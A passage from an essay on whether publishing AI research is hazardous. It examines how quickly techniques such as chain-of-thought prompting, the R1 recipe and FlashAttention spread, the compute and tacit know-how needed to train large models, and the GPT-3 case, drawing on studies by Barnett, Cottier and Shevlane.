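| Chain-of-thought prompting (January 2022) | Access to a model of about 100 billion parameters and eight worked examples | GSM8K score up from 17.9% to 56.9% | Kojima and colleagues, April to May 2022, with one member from Google | About three months |
| One-sentence version (May 2022) | Access to the same kind of model | GSM8K score up from 10.4% to 40.7% | Hard to date | Possibly the same day |
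| R1 recipe (January 2025) | An open base model, problems a program can check, and modest compute | AIME score up from 15.6% to 77.9% for DeepSeek; average scores up 9 to 22 points for small models | The Berkeley team's number puzzle | A few weeks at most |
| FlashAttention (May 2022) | Importing the released code | GPT-2 training 1.7 to 3.5 times as fast | Nvidia and MosaicML in MLPerf, November 2022, or earlier | Under six months |

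Like the step-by-step sentence, the R1 recipe and FlashAttention were easy to use because others had already done the hard part. Other developers had released the base models on which people tried the recipe, and Dao and colleagues had written the difficult code for FlashAttention.

### How long do techniques usually take to spread?

Three cases are too few to show much about the typical technique, and recent attempts to measure adoption have mostly not measured how quickly techniques are taken up. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counts the scientific papers that use each language model in each calendar year after its release and fits a curve to find when use peaks. It tracks models rather than methods, and yearly counts could not detect a lag of weeks for either.

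*Frontier Lag* (2026) measures how far behind the best available model researchers are when they test AI. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available, and the median gap was 12.63 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Because the sample includes only such papers, the median doesn't measure how common the gap is. These researchers used a weaker model even though switching would have taken little more than changing a name in their code, so ease of use does not guarantee quick uptake.

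*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the combined effect of many techniques by fitting a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is consistent with ideas spreading quickly but doesn't show that they did, because a uniform two-year delay in adoption would shift the whole curve two years later without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues also left out methods applied after the main training run, such as chain-of-thought prompting.

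No comparable measurement of how long techniques take to spread seems to exist. Making one would require each technique's publication date and the date it first appeared in someone else's code, including for techniques that failed.

### How many ideas are cheap to develop?

A related question is how much compute researchers need to come up with such ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text, that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second.

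Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these compute the same result more efficiently, so their inventors could check them with a few short runs, without fully training a model. Barnett found that limiting researchers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s (data-centre GPUs from Nvidia). He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

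The quarter of innovations that used negligible operations is less accessible than it sounds. Several of them spread training over many chips, so their inventors needed those chips, if only briefly. By Barnett's figures, five of the nine used more hardware than eight H100s provide, and one, a method for splitting up training that Nvidia's researchers worked on, used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A reader with eight chips could understand such a paper but would have little use for it.

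Barnett lists the weaknesses of his estimates. Papers seldom report failed experiments and early trials, so finding these ideas took more compute than his figures show, possibly much more. Many of the papers tested an idea only at small scale, and confirming that it works in a very large model can take much more compute than the original research. He also left out the earlier work on which each paper built, and everything inside closed models such as OpenAI's. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the published figures may exceed what was necessary.

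Barnett gives hardware figures for 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those needed no more than about eight H100s. The 13 without figures include those with the largest operation counts, such as several of DeepSeek's own changes to model design. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but it depends on how the 13 are counted.

The cost is also rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computing power, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. Small groups could then discover fewer ideas, though ideas that need little computing power might keep appearing.

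Barnett's study measures how much compute it takes to develop an idea, which matters most for judging whether others would have the idea without the publication. If a university group could have found an idea on eight chips, many others might find it too, so publishing it adds less. Using an idea can take far more compute than developing it. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older GPUs, but building a leading model with it today takes a very large cluster.

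### Ideas that waited for years

Barnett's catalogue also includes ideas that DeepSeek used only years after they were published. Warp specialization, which gives different groups of GPU threads different jobs, was published in February 2014 and took almost eleven years to reach DeepSeek-V3. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text using the text on both sides, took nearly two and a half years.

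Barnett doesn't calculate adoption lags, but his dates allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V3 used twelve innovations from outside the company. When its report appeared in December 2024, their median age was a little over three years, and the youngest was eight months old. These ages are upper limits on the lag, because others had used most of the techniques long before DeepSeek did. Still, they show that a strong developer uses ideas of all ages, and that only a small part of them come from the newest papers.

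The ideas that spread quickly had slow starts. Models were writing out intermediate steps by 2017 at the latest, but they had to be trained on large sets of worked solutions, which were expensive to write. The idea spread once models were large enough to pick it up from eight examples. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in 2024, but most teams kept training models to imitate written answers before any reinforcement learning until R1 showed how far the algorithm could go by itself. Outsiders could have tried this a year earlier, but R1 gave them a reason to in January 2025, which makes it partly a case of Bostrom's attention hazard. A paper can go unread for years and still add to the harm when a later success draws people to it.

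Looking only at ideas that caught on also makes fast adoption seem more common than it is. Chain-of-thought prompting and FlashAttention are famous because they spread. Dao and colleagues mention many approximate attention methods that did not. These methods save arithmetic by giving up some accuracy, but many were no faster in practice, and few people used them. Barnett's catalogue has the same bias, since it lists only innovations that appeared in successful models. A reviewer cannot yet know whether the idea in a new paper will spread. If 1 in 50 easily copied ideas is worth copying, most papers that look idea-limited will be harmless because they are of little use.

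### Fast adoption and harm

In the formula from the previous section, a short lag means that p, the chance that a reader can use the result, rises quickly, but it doesn't affect how many of those readers would misuse the result or how much harm each would do. Most tricks that spread quickly are harmless. FlashAttention made Uni-Fold, an open program for predicting the shapes of proteins, 2.6 times as fast as AlphaFold, and nearly halved the training time of a model for medical text at Stanford. The R1 recipe works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek found that training only on rewards from such checks left its model weak at writing and open-ended questions.

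Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be the plainest hazardous case, because anyone with access to the model could use them at once.

For people who worry instead about the pace of the leading developers, FlashAttention looks more serious than the step-by-step sentence, since it reduces the cost of training models of every size and Meta used it for Llama 3. But Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, who worked in industry, published a way to compute attention without storing the full table in December 2021, five months before FlashAttention. They also discussed their method with Dao's team. Nvidia's engineers had already fused several of the steps into one program. With so many people working on the same bottleneck, the paper probably brought the speed-up forward by months, and its quick adoption was partly a sign that its readers had nearly reached the same result.

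## What makes a published result hard to execute?

Chain-of-thought prompting and the R1 recipe depend on models that few readers could have trained. Several developers have published logs and failure counts from their training runs, which show where a reader trying to repeat one would get stuck.

### Preparing the data

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model built to match GPT-3, on 992 GPUs. The team merged several public text collections, removed near-duplicate documents and kept only the longest comment chain from each Reddit discussion, which cut the Reddit data by about two-thirds. The full dataset had about 180 billion tokens. The team also left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, some because they seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter test model unstable. The paper lists the parts they kept, so a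 reader can copy the choice, but it doesn't identify which of the omitted parts caused the instability.

Mistakes in the data can stay hidden until late in the run. Researchers at Marin, a project that develops its models in public, were finishing a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 when they found that questions from the GSM8K test had slipped into the training text. This happened because the cluster still held an old copy of a dataset that the team had since cleaned. The leak should have raised the model's score, but the leaked questions were laid out differently from the standard test, on which the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

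Marin's team had also shuffled the text badly. To get a random-looking order without storing a long list, their program put at position x the item numbered

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items and a and b are fixed numbers. Neighbouring positions therefore hold items that lie a places apart in the original file, so if a is very small, a batch can consist of similar texts. Near step 190,000 the training loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) shifted and never returned, although the loss on separate test text stayed steady. The team changed the shuffle and the mathematics data, went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last 32,000 steps. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

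### Splitting the model across chips

At each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the program works out how to change every parameter to reduce the loss. Dwarkesh, in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, puts the total work at 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts, and in about four more operations when the program works out the changes. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers calculated that their budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would suit a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and 6ND gives about the same total. Each of their H100s managed about 400 trillion operations a second, so one H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to do all the work.

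The model does not fit on one chip either. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of the final Llama 3 model fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training also requires memory for the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that Adam, a common optimizer, uses six times as much memory as the weights.

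Engineers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work. In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then combine their results so every copy changes in the same way.

*Tensor parallelism* splits each large table of parameters across several chips, which do one multiplication together. The chips must exchange partial results constantly, so engineers usually keep them inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

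*Pipeline parallelism* gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers of the model, as on an assembly line. Later groups wait for the first batch to reach them, and earlier groups run out of work before the last batch has finished. The waiting time, as a fraction of the useful time, is

(P − 1) / (V · M)

where P is the number of groups in the line, M is the number of small batches that pass through, and V is the number of separate stages each group handles. With four groups, eight small batches and one stage per group, the chips wait for three-eighths as long as they work. Giving each group two shorter stages halves the wait.

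For Llama 3, Meta split each table across 8 GPUs and the layers across 16 such groups, so one copy of the model took 128 GPUs. It ran 128 copies at once, on 16,384 GPUs.

All these methods are published, but making them fast took further work. Meta's engineers rewrote the schedule of the pipeline, removed a layer from each of its ends to balance the load, and wrote one program to estimate memory use and another to predict speed. They also compared the loss under different ways of dividing the model, which should all give the same result, and fixed several bugs that this revealed. The GPUs reached 41% of their theoretical speed.

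*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, includes figures for Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. When its engineers went from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell by 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second (presumably per GPU). They had to make several changes to how they divided the model to recover the lost throughput. Correcting a mismatch of number formats in one component made training 13.7% faster, and skipping unnecessary padding improved performance by 14.5%. A reader who knew only the finished design would have to find such problems for themselves.

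### Choosing settings that hold at scale

Researchers training a small model can try many settings and keep the best, but nobody can do that when a run takes weeks. When Zhang, Roller and colleagues trained OPT at Meta, they largely copied GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of instability. They had about 1,024 GPUs for three months, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes built around the 114-page logbook that Meta released with the model. A bug in their tensor parallelism code wasted some of the early tuning runs, and settings that had worked on smaller models did not always suit the large one. They also abandoned a full-scale attempt, run 11, and changed direction with run 12.

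Meta's Llama 3 researchers reduced the guesswork in training a large model by running smaller trials first. They trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using at most 10²² operations for each. They fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to a run with 3,800 times as many operations as the largest trial. Their forecast for one reasoning test was only slightly below the final model's score. At the speeds Meta reports, one server with eight H100s would need about five weeks for the largest trial, so a well-funded university could repeat parts of this study.

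Speed is harder to extrapolate from small tests. Wan and colleagues found that optimizations and ways of dividing a model that engineers had developed in such tests were often suboptimal at large scale, and that new code could contain errors that had not shown up earlier. ByteDance's engineers therefore keep changing the program while it runs. One job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 separate runs in ten days, some ending in faults and others because someone wanted to adjust the training.

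### Keeping thousands of chips running

One failed GPU can stop a whole training run, so engineers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model and the state of the run. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine and resume from the latest checkpoint.

Published failure counts cover runs of very different sizes. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) includes the figure for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure for a job on 1,024 GPUs. The last column of the table is the number of GPUs multiplied by the average time between interruptions.

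| Run | GPUs | Reported interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months | About 14,000 |
| A job at Meta | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | About 8,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 unexpected ones in 54 days | About 51,000 |
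| Meta's 2026 system | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | About 30,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because BLOOM's covers only GPU failures, while Llama 3's also includes software faults and unplanned maintenance. Even so, if failures depended only on the number of chips, the 1,024-GPU job's record would imply an interruption every half hour on Llama 3's cluster. Meta's engineers had an unexpected one about every three hours. Better hardware or better management explains the difference, but the counts don't show how much each contributed. Wan and colleagues describe Meta's interval as 2.78 hours between hardware failures, but that figure is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones.

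Much of the skill lies in recovering quickly. When OPT's engineers restarted by hand, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the run was productive only 52 to 59% of the time, a range that reflects disagreement about whether it lasted 56 days or 63. Llama 3's training was productive more than 90% of the time and needed significant intervention from engineers only three times. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, partly by keeping tested spare machines ready.

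Smaller teams still handle some training failures by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training open models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on a new cluster, where somebody had to submit a new job after every error. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week and four spare machines kept alongside the 60 in use.

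Some faults give no error message. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs, most of which were much smaller than Llama 3's. In about 11% of incidents, a job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers with no indication of the cause. A job that hangs may log nothing until a timer expires after 30 or 60 minutes. The same symptom can also have different causes. Among large jobs in one month, 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses came from the hardware or system software and the rest from the engineers' own code.

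The hardest faults come from GPUs that sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error. Because the machines combine their results at every step, one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model, making its source hard to find. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find such GPUs.

### Diagnosing a run whose loss diverges

A run can also go wrong even when every machine works. The loss should fall slowly, but it sometimes jumps, and after a bad jump it may keep rising instead of recovering. Engineers call this *divergence*.

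When OPT's loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters. This usually worked if they chose the right checkpoint. They noticed that divergences tended to come when the values in the model's last layer spiked and the *loss scale*, a factor that keeps small numbers from rounding to zero, collapsed. They therefore restarted from points where the scale was still at least 1 and the last layer's values would shrink afterwards. Early in training, they also lowered the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. Switching to a simpler optimizer did not help because progress soon stalled. Resetting the loss scale only sometimes rescued the run.

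Marin's log shows how long a diagnosis can take. The team scaled up a recipe from 8 billion parameters, where it had worked, to 32 billion, and the loss began to spike. Some outside experts said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The model kept recovering, so the team carried on and tightened the limits on the model's updates at about steps 56,000 and 72,000. They then accidentally turned off the newer limit for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable.

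The team next tried "necromancy", their name for rebuilding the optimizer's records of past updates from the last good checkpoint. The run stabilized for a few thousand steps, and then the problem returned. A different optimizer, Muon, also worked for a while before the loss started to climb. Finally they changed the model's design by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that the attention mechanism compares so that they cannot grow too large. They kept the other weights from step 80,000. The loss returned to its earlier level within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

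Other teams had already reported that QK-Norm helped large models resist spikes, and Marin's researchers had considered using it at the start. They left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it, a choice they later attributed to "some hubris". They knew about the technique but could not tell whether their model needed it. Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, and its researchers reported few spikes and no need to intervene.

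According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Arcee trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens without any loss spikes, so divergence is not inevitable at this size. A reader can copy the settings of a stable run, but a report of a successful run does not show how far those settings can change before training fails.

### What money, disclosure and practice can each supply

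Money removes many of these obstacles because it buys chips, spare machines, trial runs and hours of stress testing. According to the OPT logbook, leaving the cluster idle cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the 63 calendar days of the final run would cost about $3.8 million, not counting the earlier experiments. A better paper wouldn't enable a team that can't pay for such a run to do it.

Other obstacles exist because developers withhold something they know, as DeepSeek does with its private training examples. Meta's Llama 3 researchers report raising the share of mathematical text during training and lowering the share of material they had found to be poor, but they give no amounts in that account. One employee could pass such knowledge to a rival in a message, so secrecy protects it only as long as everyone who knows it keeps quiet.

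Some know-how, though, has never been written down, and only this is tacit in the strict sense. There is less of it than there appears to be from outside. Meta explains in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it released all its notes so that other researchers could more easily build on the work. The engineers had recorded why they changed a setting or stopped a run, which the loss curves alone would not show. In 2021, a reader might have thought that much of this could only be learned through experience, but a year later it was in a public file.

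The remaining difficulty is judging cases the notes do not cover. For example, OPT's rule for choosing a checkpoint depends partly on the loss scale, which anyone can look up. But it also requires the last layer's values to shrink after the restart, and an engineer must either try the restart or guess from experience whether they will. Marin's advisers had plenty of experience and looked at the same curves, but they still disagreed.

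### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Li and colleagues apply to machine learning. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what writers leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. For example, a paper may describe a new way of training a model without mentioning that it reuses another group's data sampling method. The writers could have explained this, so relational knowledge counts as information that developers know but have not disclosed, even if they did not mean to hide it.

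*Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from a person's experience and is hard to put into words. Li and colleagues give the example of judging from a training log whether a program is working correctly. An engineer uses this kind of knowledge to decide that a spike in the log will pass. The term comes from the Greek word for body and fits awkwardly here, because the engineer learns the skill by watching many runs and does nothing physical.

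*Collective* tacit knowledge lies in a community's habits, and no single member could fully describe it. In machine learning it includes standard ways of preparing data and training tricks that people use without discussing them. One such trick is to skip any update much larger than the recent average. It was in the public code of another open project, OLMo, but Marin's team learned it only when Luca Soldaini pointed it out, and they modelled their version on OLMo's. Li and colleagues consider collective knowledge the hardest of the three kinds to acquire, because a newcomer has to infer it from many groups' programs.

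### How far the comparison with laboratory work holds

Collins's categories come from studying how scientists reproduce one another's work. Know-how should matter less for software than for a laboratory instrument such as a laser. Copies of a program are identical, whereas lasers built from the same drawing may behave differently. OPT's team eased the pressure on the model's internal values and sped up training by switching to a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software, without having to learn how Nvidia's engineers had achieved these improvements.

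Programmers also get quick feedback. They can run a tiny model in seconds to see whether the parts fit together, so a wrong guess wastes almost no time or compute. If a result works on a small model, readers can make up for much of the missing know-how by trial and error, as outsiders did with the R1 recipe.

Both advantages shrink as the run grows. Identical code can fail on new hardware, as Solar Open's engineers found when some of the software they depended on did not yet support their Nvidia B200 GPUs. Large clusters also have physical problems. Llama 3's training slowed by 1 to 2% at certain times of day because midday heat affected the GPUs. When tens of thousands of chips paused or started together, the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts. Meta could not give readers practice in managing its data centre by publishing files.

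Feedback is also slower in large training runs. Marin's serious instability appeared only after more than 2 trillion tokens, about 40% of the way through the final model's training. OPT's team had three months, and its final run took about two, so there was no time for a second full attempt. A team in that position learns by trial and error about as slowly as people who build machines. The comparison with laboratory work is therefore much stronger for the largest runs than for results that show up in small models, where it is weak.

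### Can a reader hire the expertise?

If know-how is in people's heads, a company that can afford 16,000 GPUs can also hire people who have used them. On this view, know-how is just another cost of execution, and reviewers need only ask how much money it takes to execute a result.

Engineers who already run supercomputers can learn the main lessons of pretraining LLMs quickly enough to make a course worthwhile. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is a talk for these engineers, with advice from the laboratory's own runs. Marin's researchers trained a model about as good as Google's Gemma 3 27B, by the average of 19 tests, and got some of their most useful advice free. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), recovery after losing borrowed chips was nearly automatic because the software was mature.

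Hiring works less well when the skill belongs to an organization. Llama 3 depended on Meta's own job scheduler, storage system and communication software, which many engineers had built over years. Someone who left Meta would know how these worked but would still need colleagues and time to rebuild them. Few people have managed a training run on tens of thousands of GPUs, so not every buyer of chips could hire one of them. A criminal group would find hiring even harder, since it can't advertise openly.

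Meta's next generation of models suggests that even an experienced organization with money, chips and a successful run behind it can fail. Lockwood reports in *Llama 4* that Meta trained Behemoth, the largest model in that family, on 32,000 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens, then abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. This is one outside researcher's reading, and the cause may have been the design or the data rather than a lack of skill.

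A paper adds little for a company that can hire someone who worked on the result. It matters more to a group that has enough chips and general skill but no access to such a person.

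## Does the bottleneck depend on who reads the paper?

In May 2020, OpenAI published a description of its language model GPT-3. By the end of that year, DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, had trained a stronger model. EleutherAI, a loose collective of mostly part-time researchers, read the same description and spent more than a year trying to build a model as large, without success.

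### What readers learned from GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, whose design had hardly changed from GPT-2's. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it and over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its training text came to 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 for GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, compared with 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, by the estimates that Shevlane cites in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work.

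Before GPT-3, developers who wanted a model to do a new task usually trained it further on examples of that task. GPT-3's users could put the examples in the prompt instead. For instance, a prompt could give "sea otter" with its French translation and then the word "cheese", and the model was supposed to write "fromage". OpenAI's researchers typically supplied 10 to 100 examples. Averaged over 42 tests, scores rose faster with model size when the prompt contained examples than when it contained only an instruction.

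OpenAI's researchers had some reason to expect a larger model to do better. In January 2020 they had published *scaling laws*, regular relationships between a model's scale and how well it predicts text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explains that error on a broad mix of text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, but performance on a particular task may improve less smoothly.

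Readers of both papers learned that a familiar design would keep improving as it got bigger, and that the resulting model could do useful things nobody had trained it to do. OpenAI also published the design and many of the settings, but not its training software or the weights.

### What did each group of readers lack?

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced what other developers did with this information. He examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a model to be trained to predict text using at least 10²³ operations. For each model he estimated the cost, compute and team size, and recorded what the developers had disclosed.

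Cottier then asked whether each developer had obtained what it needed by using published material, rebuilding an existing model from scratch, making a modest change to a known method, or finding the same idea independently. He relied on public documents and on interviews or e-mails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered.

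Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google's own AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scaling were. Once they knew GPT-3 had worked, they built their own models. Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them.

Those laboratories gained a reason to spend money. In a simplified version of the decision, a laboratory should start a large training project if

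π · V > C

where π is the chance that the project produces a valuable model, V is what that model would be worth, and C is the cost. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including trial and error, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. Suppose a success is worth $200 million to a rival. The rival should then go ahead only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 25%. If its managers think the chance is 10%, a demonstration that raises their estimate to 60% changes the decision without teaching their engineers anything. A group with a budget of $1 million gains nothing from the same demonstration, because it cannot pay C however certain it is of success.

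For everyone else, Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle and expertise the second. He was 85% confident that the only organisations known to have built such models in the two years after GPT-3 were AI companies with more than $10 million, sometimes in partnership with universities or state bodies. He estimated that an average project would spend about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval from 3 to 81. He acknowledges that salaries understate the difficulty of finding people, since even a well-funded project can't quickly find engineers who have trained a model with billions of parameters.

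Money can partly make up for missing skill. Cottier estimated that a team with about $2 million to spend on compute would need staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, because it could not afford mistakes. A team with about $10 million could afford some failed runs, so it would need only about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them.

EleutherAI had plenty of skill and very little money. Connor Leahy, one of its leaders, had earlier reproduced GPT-2, and he told Shevlane that this was a matter of plugging the parts together. GPT-2 fitted on one GPU, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines. Leahy thought five to ten good engineers could manage this with software that Microsoft had released. Getting the chips was harder. Google lent the group processors through a scheme for researchers, but far too few, and by December 2020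 the group was ready to give up. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, then offered GPUs in exchange for help testing them, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed delivery.

In February 2022, EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, told Cottier that the group could probably have matched GPT-3 with more GPUs. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance at 40 to 50%. The group might therefore have lacked the expertise to match GPT-3 even with enough compute.

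Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, it would have saved EleutherAI about two months (one to six months) and Meta, which had more staff and experience, about two weeks (one to six weeks). The settings that OpenAI did publish saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the total compute (1 to 20%). These savings helped groups that were already building such a model, but not groups without chips.

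### How much sooner did the leading laboratories act?

If GPT-3's main effect on Google and DeepMind was to change their minds, the harm of publishing it depends on how soon they would have changed their minds anyway. Cottier tried to estimate this by asking when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. He concluded that it came about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

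0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 25 months come from extending the average trend in training compute until it reached GPT-3's level, in June 2022. But GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time, so the average trend is a poor guide to when a similar model would have appeared. Cottier therefore gave most weight to a second calculation. Models with about ten times the trend's compute were common, so he used the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That was July 2020, two months after GPT-3's publication. The 12 months come from one researcher at a safety laboratory, who remarked that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early.

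From an average of 2, 12 and 25 months, we can conclude little more than that GPT-3 was probably early. The average also depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement, and equal weights would give 13 months. The interval for the second calculation starts in December 2019, so by that method GPT-3 might even have been late. Two of the three estimates use the same data, and Cottier says his overall interval should probably be wider for that reason.

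Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He gives the same estimate and interval for how long it would have taken anyone else to either build a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither.

These guesses rest on thin evidence. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind's researchers had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, months before the GPT-3 paper, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He did not say whether he meant the paper, the later publicity or what insiders already knew, and Cottier could not separate them. Even the claim that DeepMind lacked the insight needs qualifying, since some of its researchers evidently believed in scaling before the paper came out.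 GPT-3 may have changed how much of the company's money and staff they could get.

Cottier lists other weaknesses. Many of his estimates have ranges that span a factor of ten, he generalises from a few cases in one field, and many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than hard evidence. The cost estimates for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, show how uncertain the figures are. Cottier estimated that the compute for its final training run cost $1.7 million, while the hourly rate in Meta's logbook implies about $3.8 million for the same run, including time when the machines made no progress.

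The order of the obstacles is more reliable than the estimates in months. EleutherAI's history supports that order, and a laboratory that trained a better model within seven months cannot have been very short of chips or engineers.

### Was the paper more dangerous than the model?

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an online service instead of releasing the model's weights. Customers sent text and received the model's continuation. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that OpenAI had commercial reasons for this choice, but also feared that people would use an openly available model to mass-produce disinformation. Running the model on its own computers let the company monitor customers and cut off those who broke its rules.

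The reasoning behind this arrangement was that wrongdoers would find the model the hardest part to recreate, because training it took so much compute, while the paper contained no truly novel insight. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin described models as "compressed compute". Robin thought the algorithm and the data were less sensitive because GPT-3 was built so much like GPT-2. Robin contrasted GPT-3 with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which owed more to ideas that outsiders did not know.

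Some researchers who worried about the risks of AI told a different story, which Shevlane reports. They thought the paper was the risky thing, because together with OpenAI's other papers of 2020 it showed onlookers how much they could gain from scale. It could therefore bring advanced AI closer and leave less time to prepare. Leahy told Shevlane that researchers had widely considered scaling silly before GPT-3. He called publishing it "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". (He still wanted an open copy of GPT-3, so that safety researchers without much money could study it.)

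The two sides had different readers in mind. Someone who wanted to flood a website with fake articles needed only to use GPT-3 and could not build it from the paper, so withholding the weights was the right precaution against that person. Google did not need OpenAI's weights, so withholding them from Google achieved nothing. OpenAI's reasoning fails only in assuming that a paper without a new method has no new insight. The evidence that an old method was worth a hundredfold increase in compute was new to the people who could afford one.

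OpenAI's staff had considered this danger. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the company delayed the paper, which Cottier estimates took about four months. OpenAI then published "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis, without a post on its blog. Cameron thought a delay of a few months hardly counted, and waiting was uncomfortable because another laboratory might publish first.

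The online service undid much of this effort. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July 2020, nearly two months after the paper appeared. Shevlane found that Twitter messages about it rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular showed the model writing working software. The service, which OpenAI had adopted as a measure against misuse, thus also gave the most persuasive evidence to anyone deciding whether to build a rival. Cottier puts publicity about GPT-3's abilities first in the list of factors that accelerated other projects. Once a company sells such a model, it can hardly hide the evidence that one can be built.

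Shevlane suggests another reason why OpenAI concentrated on the model. He found that people who try to limit the risks of research tend to start with what they can control and then treat it as the source of the risk. A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers, but it can't take back the knowledge that scaling works.

### What does o1 show about existence proofs?

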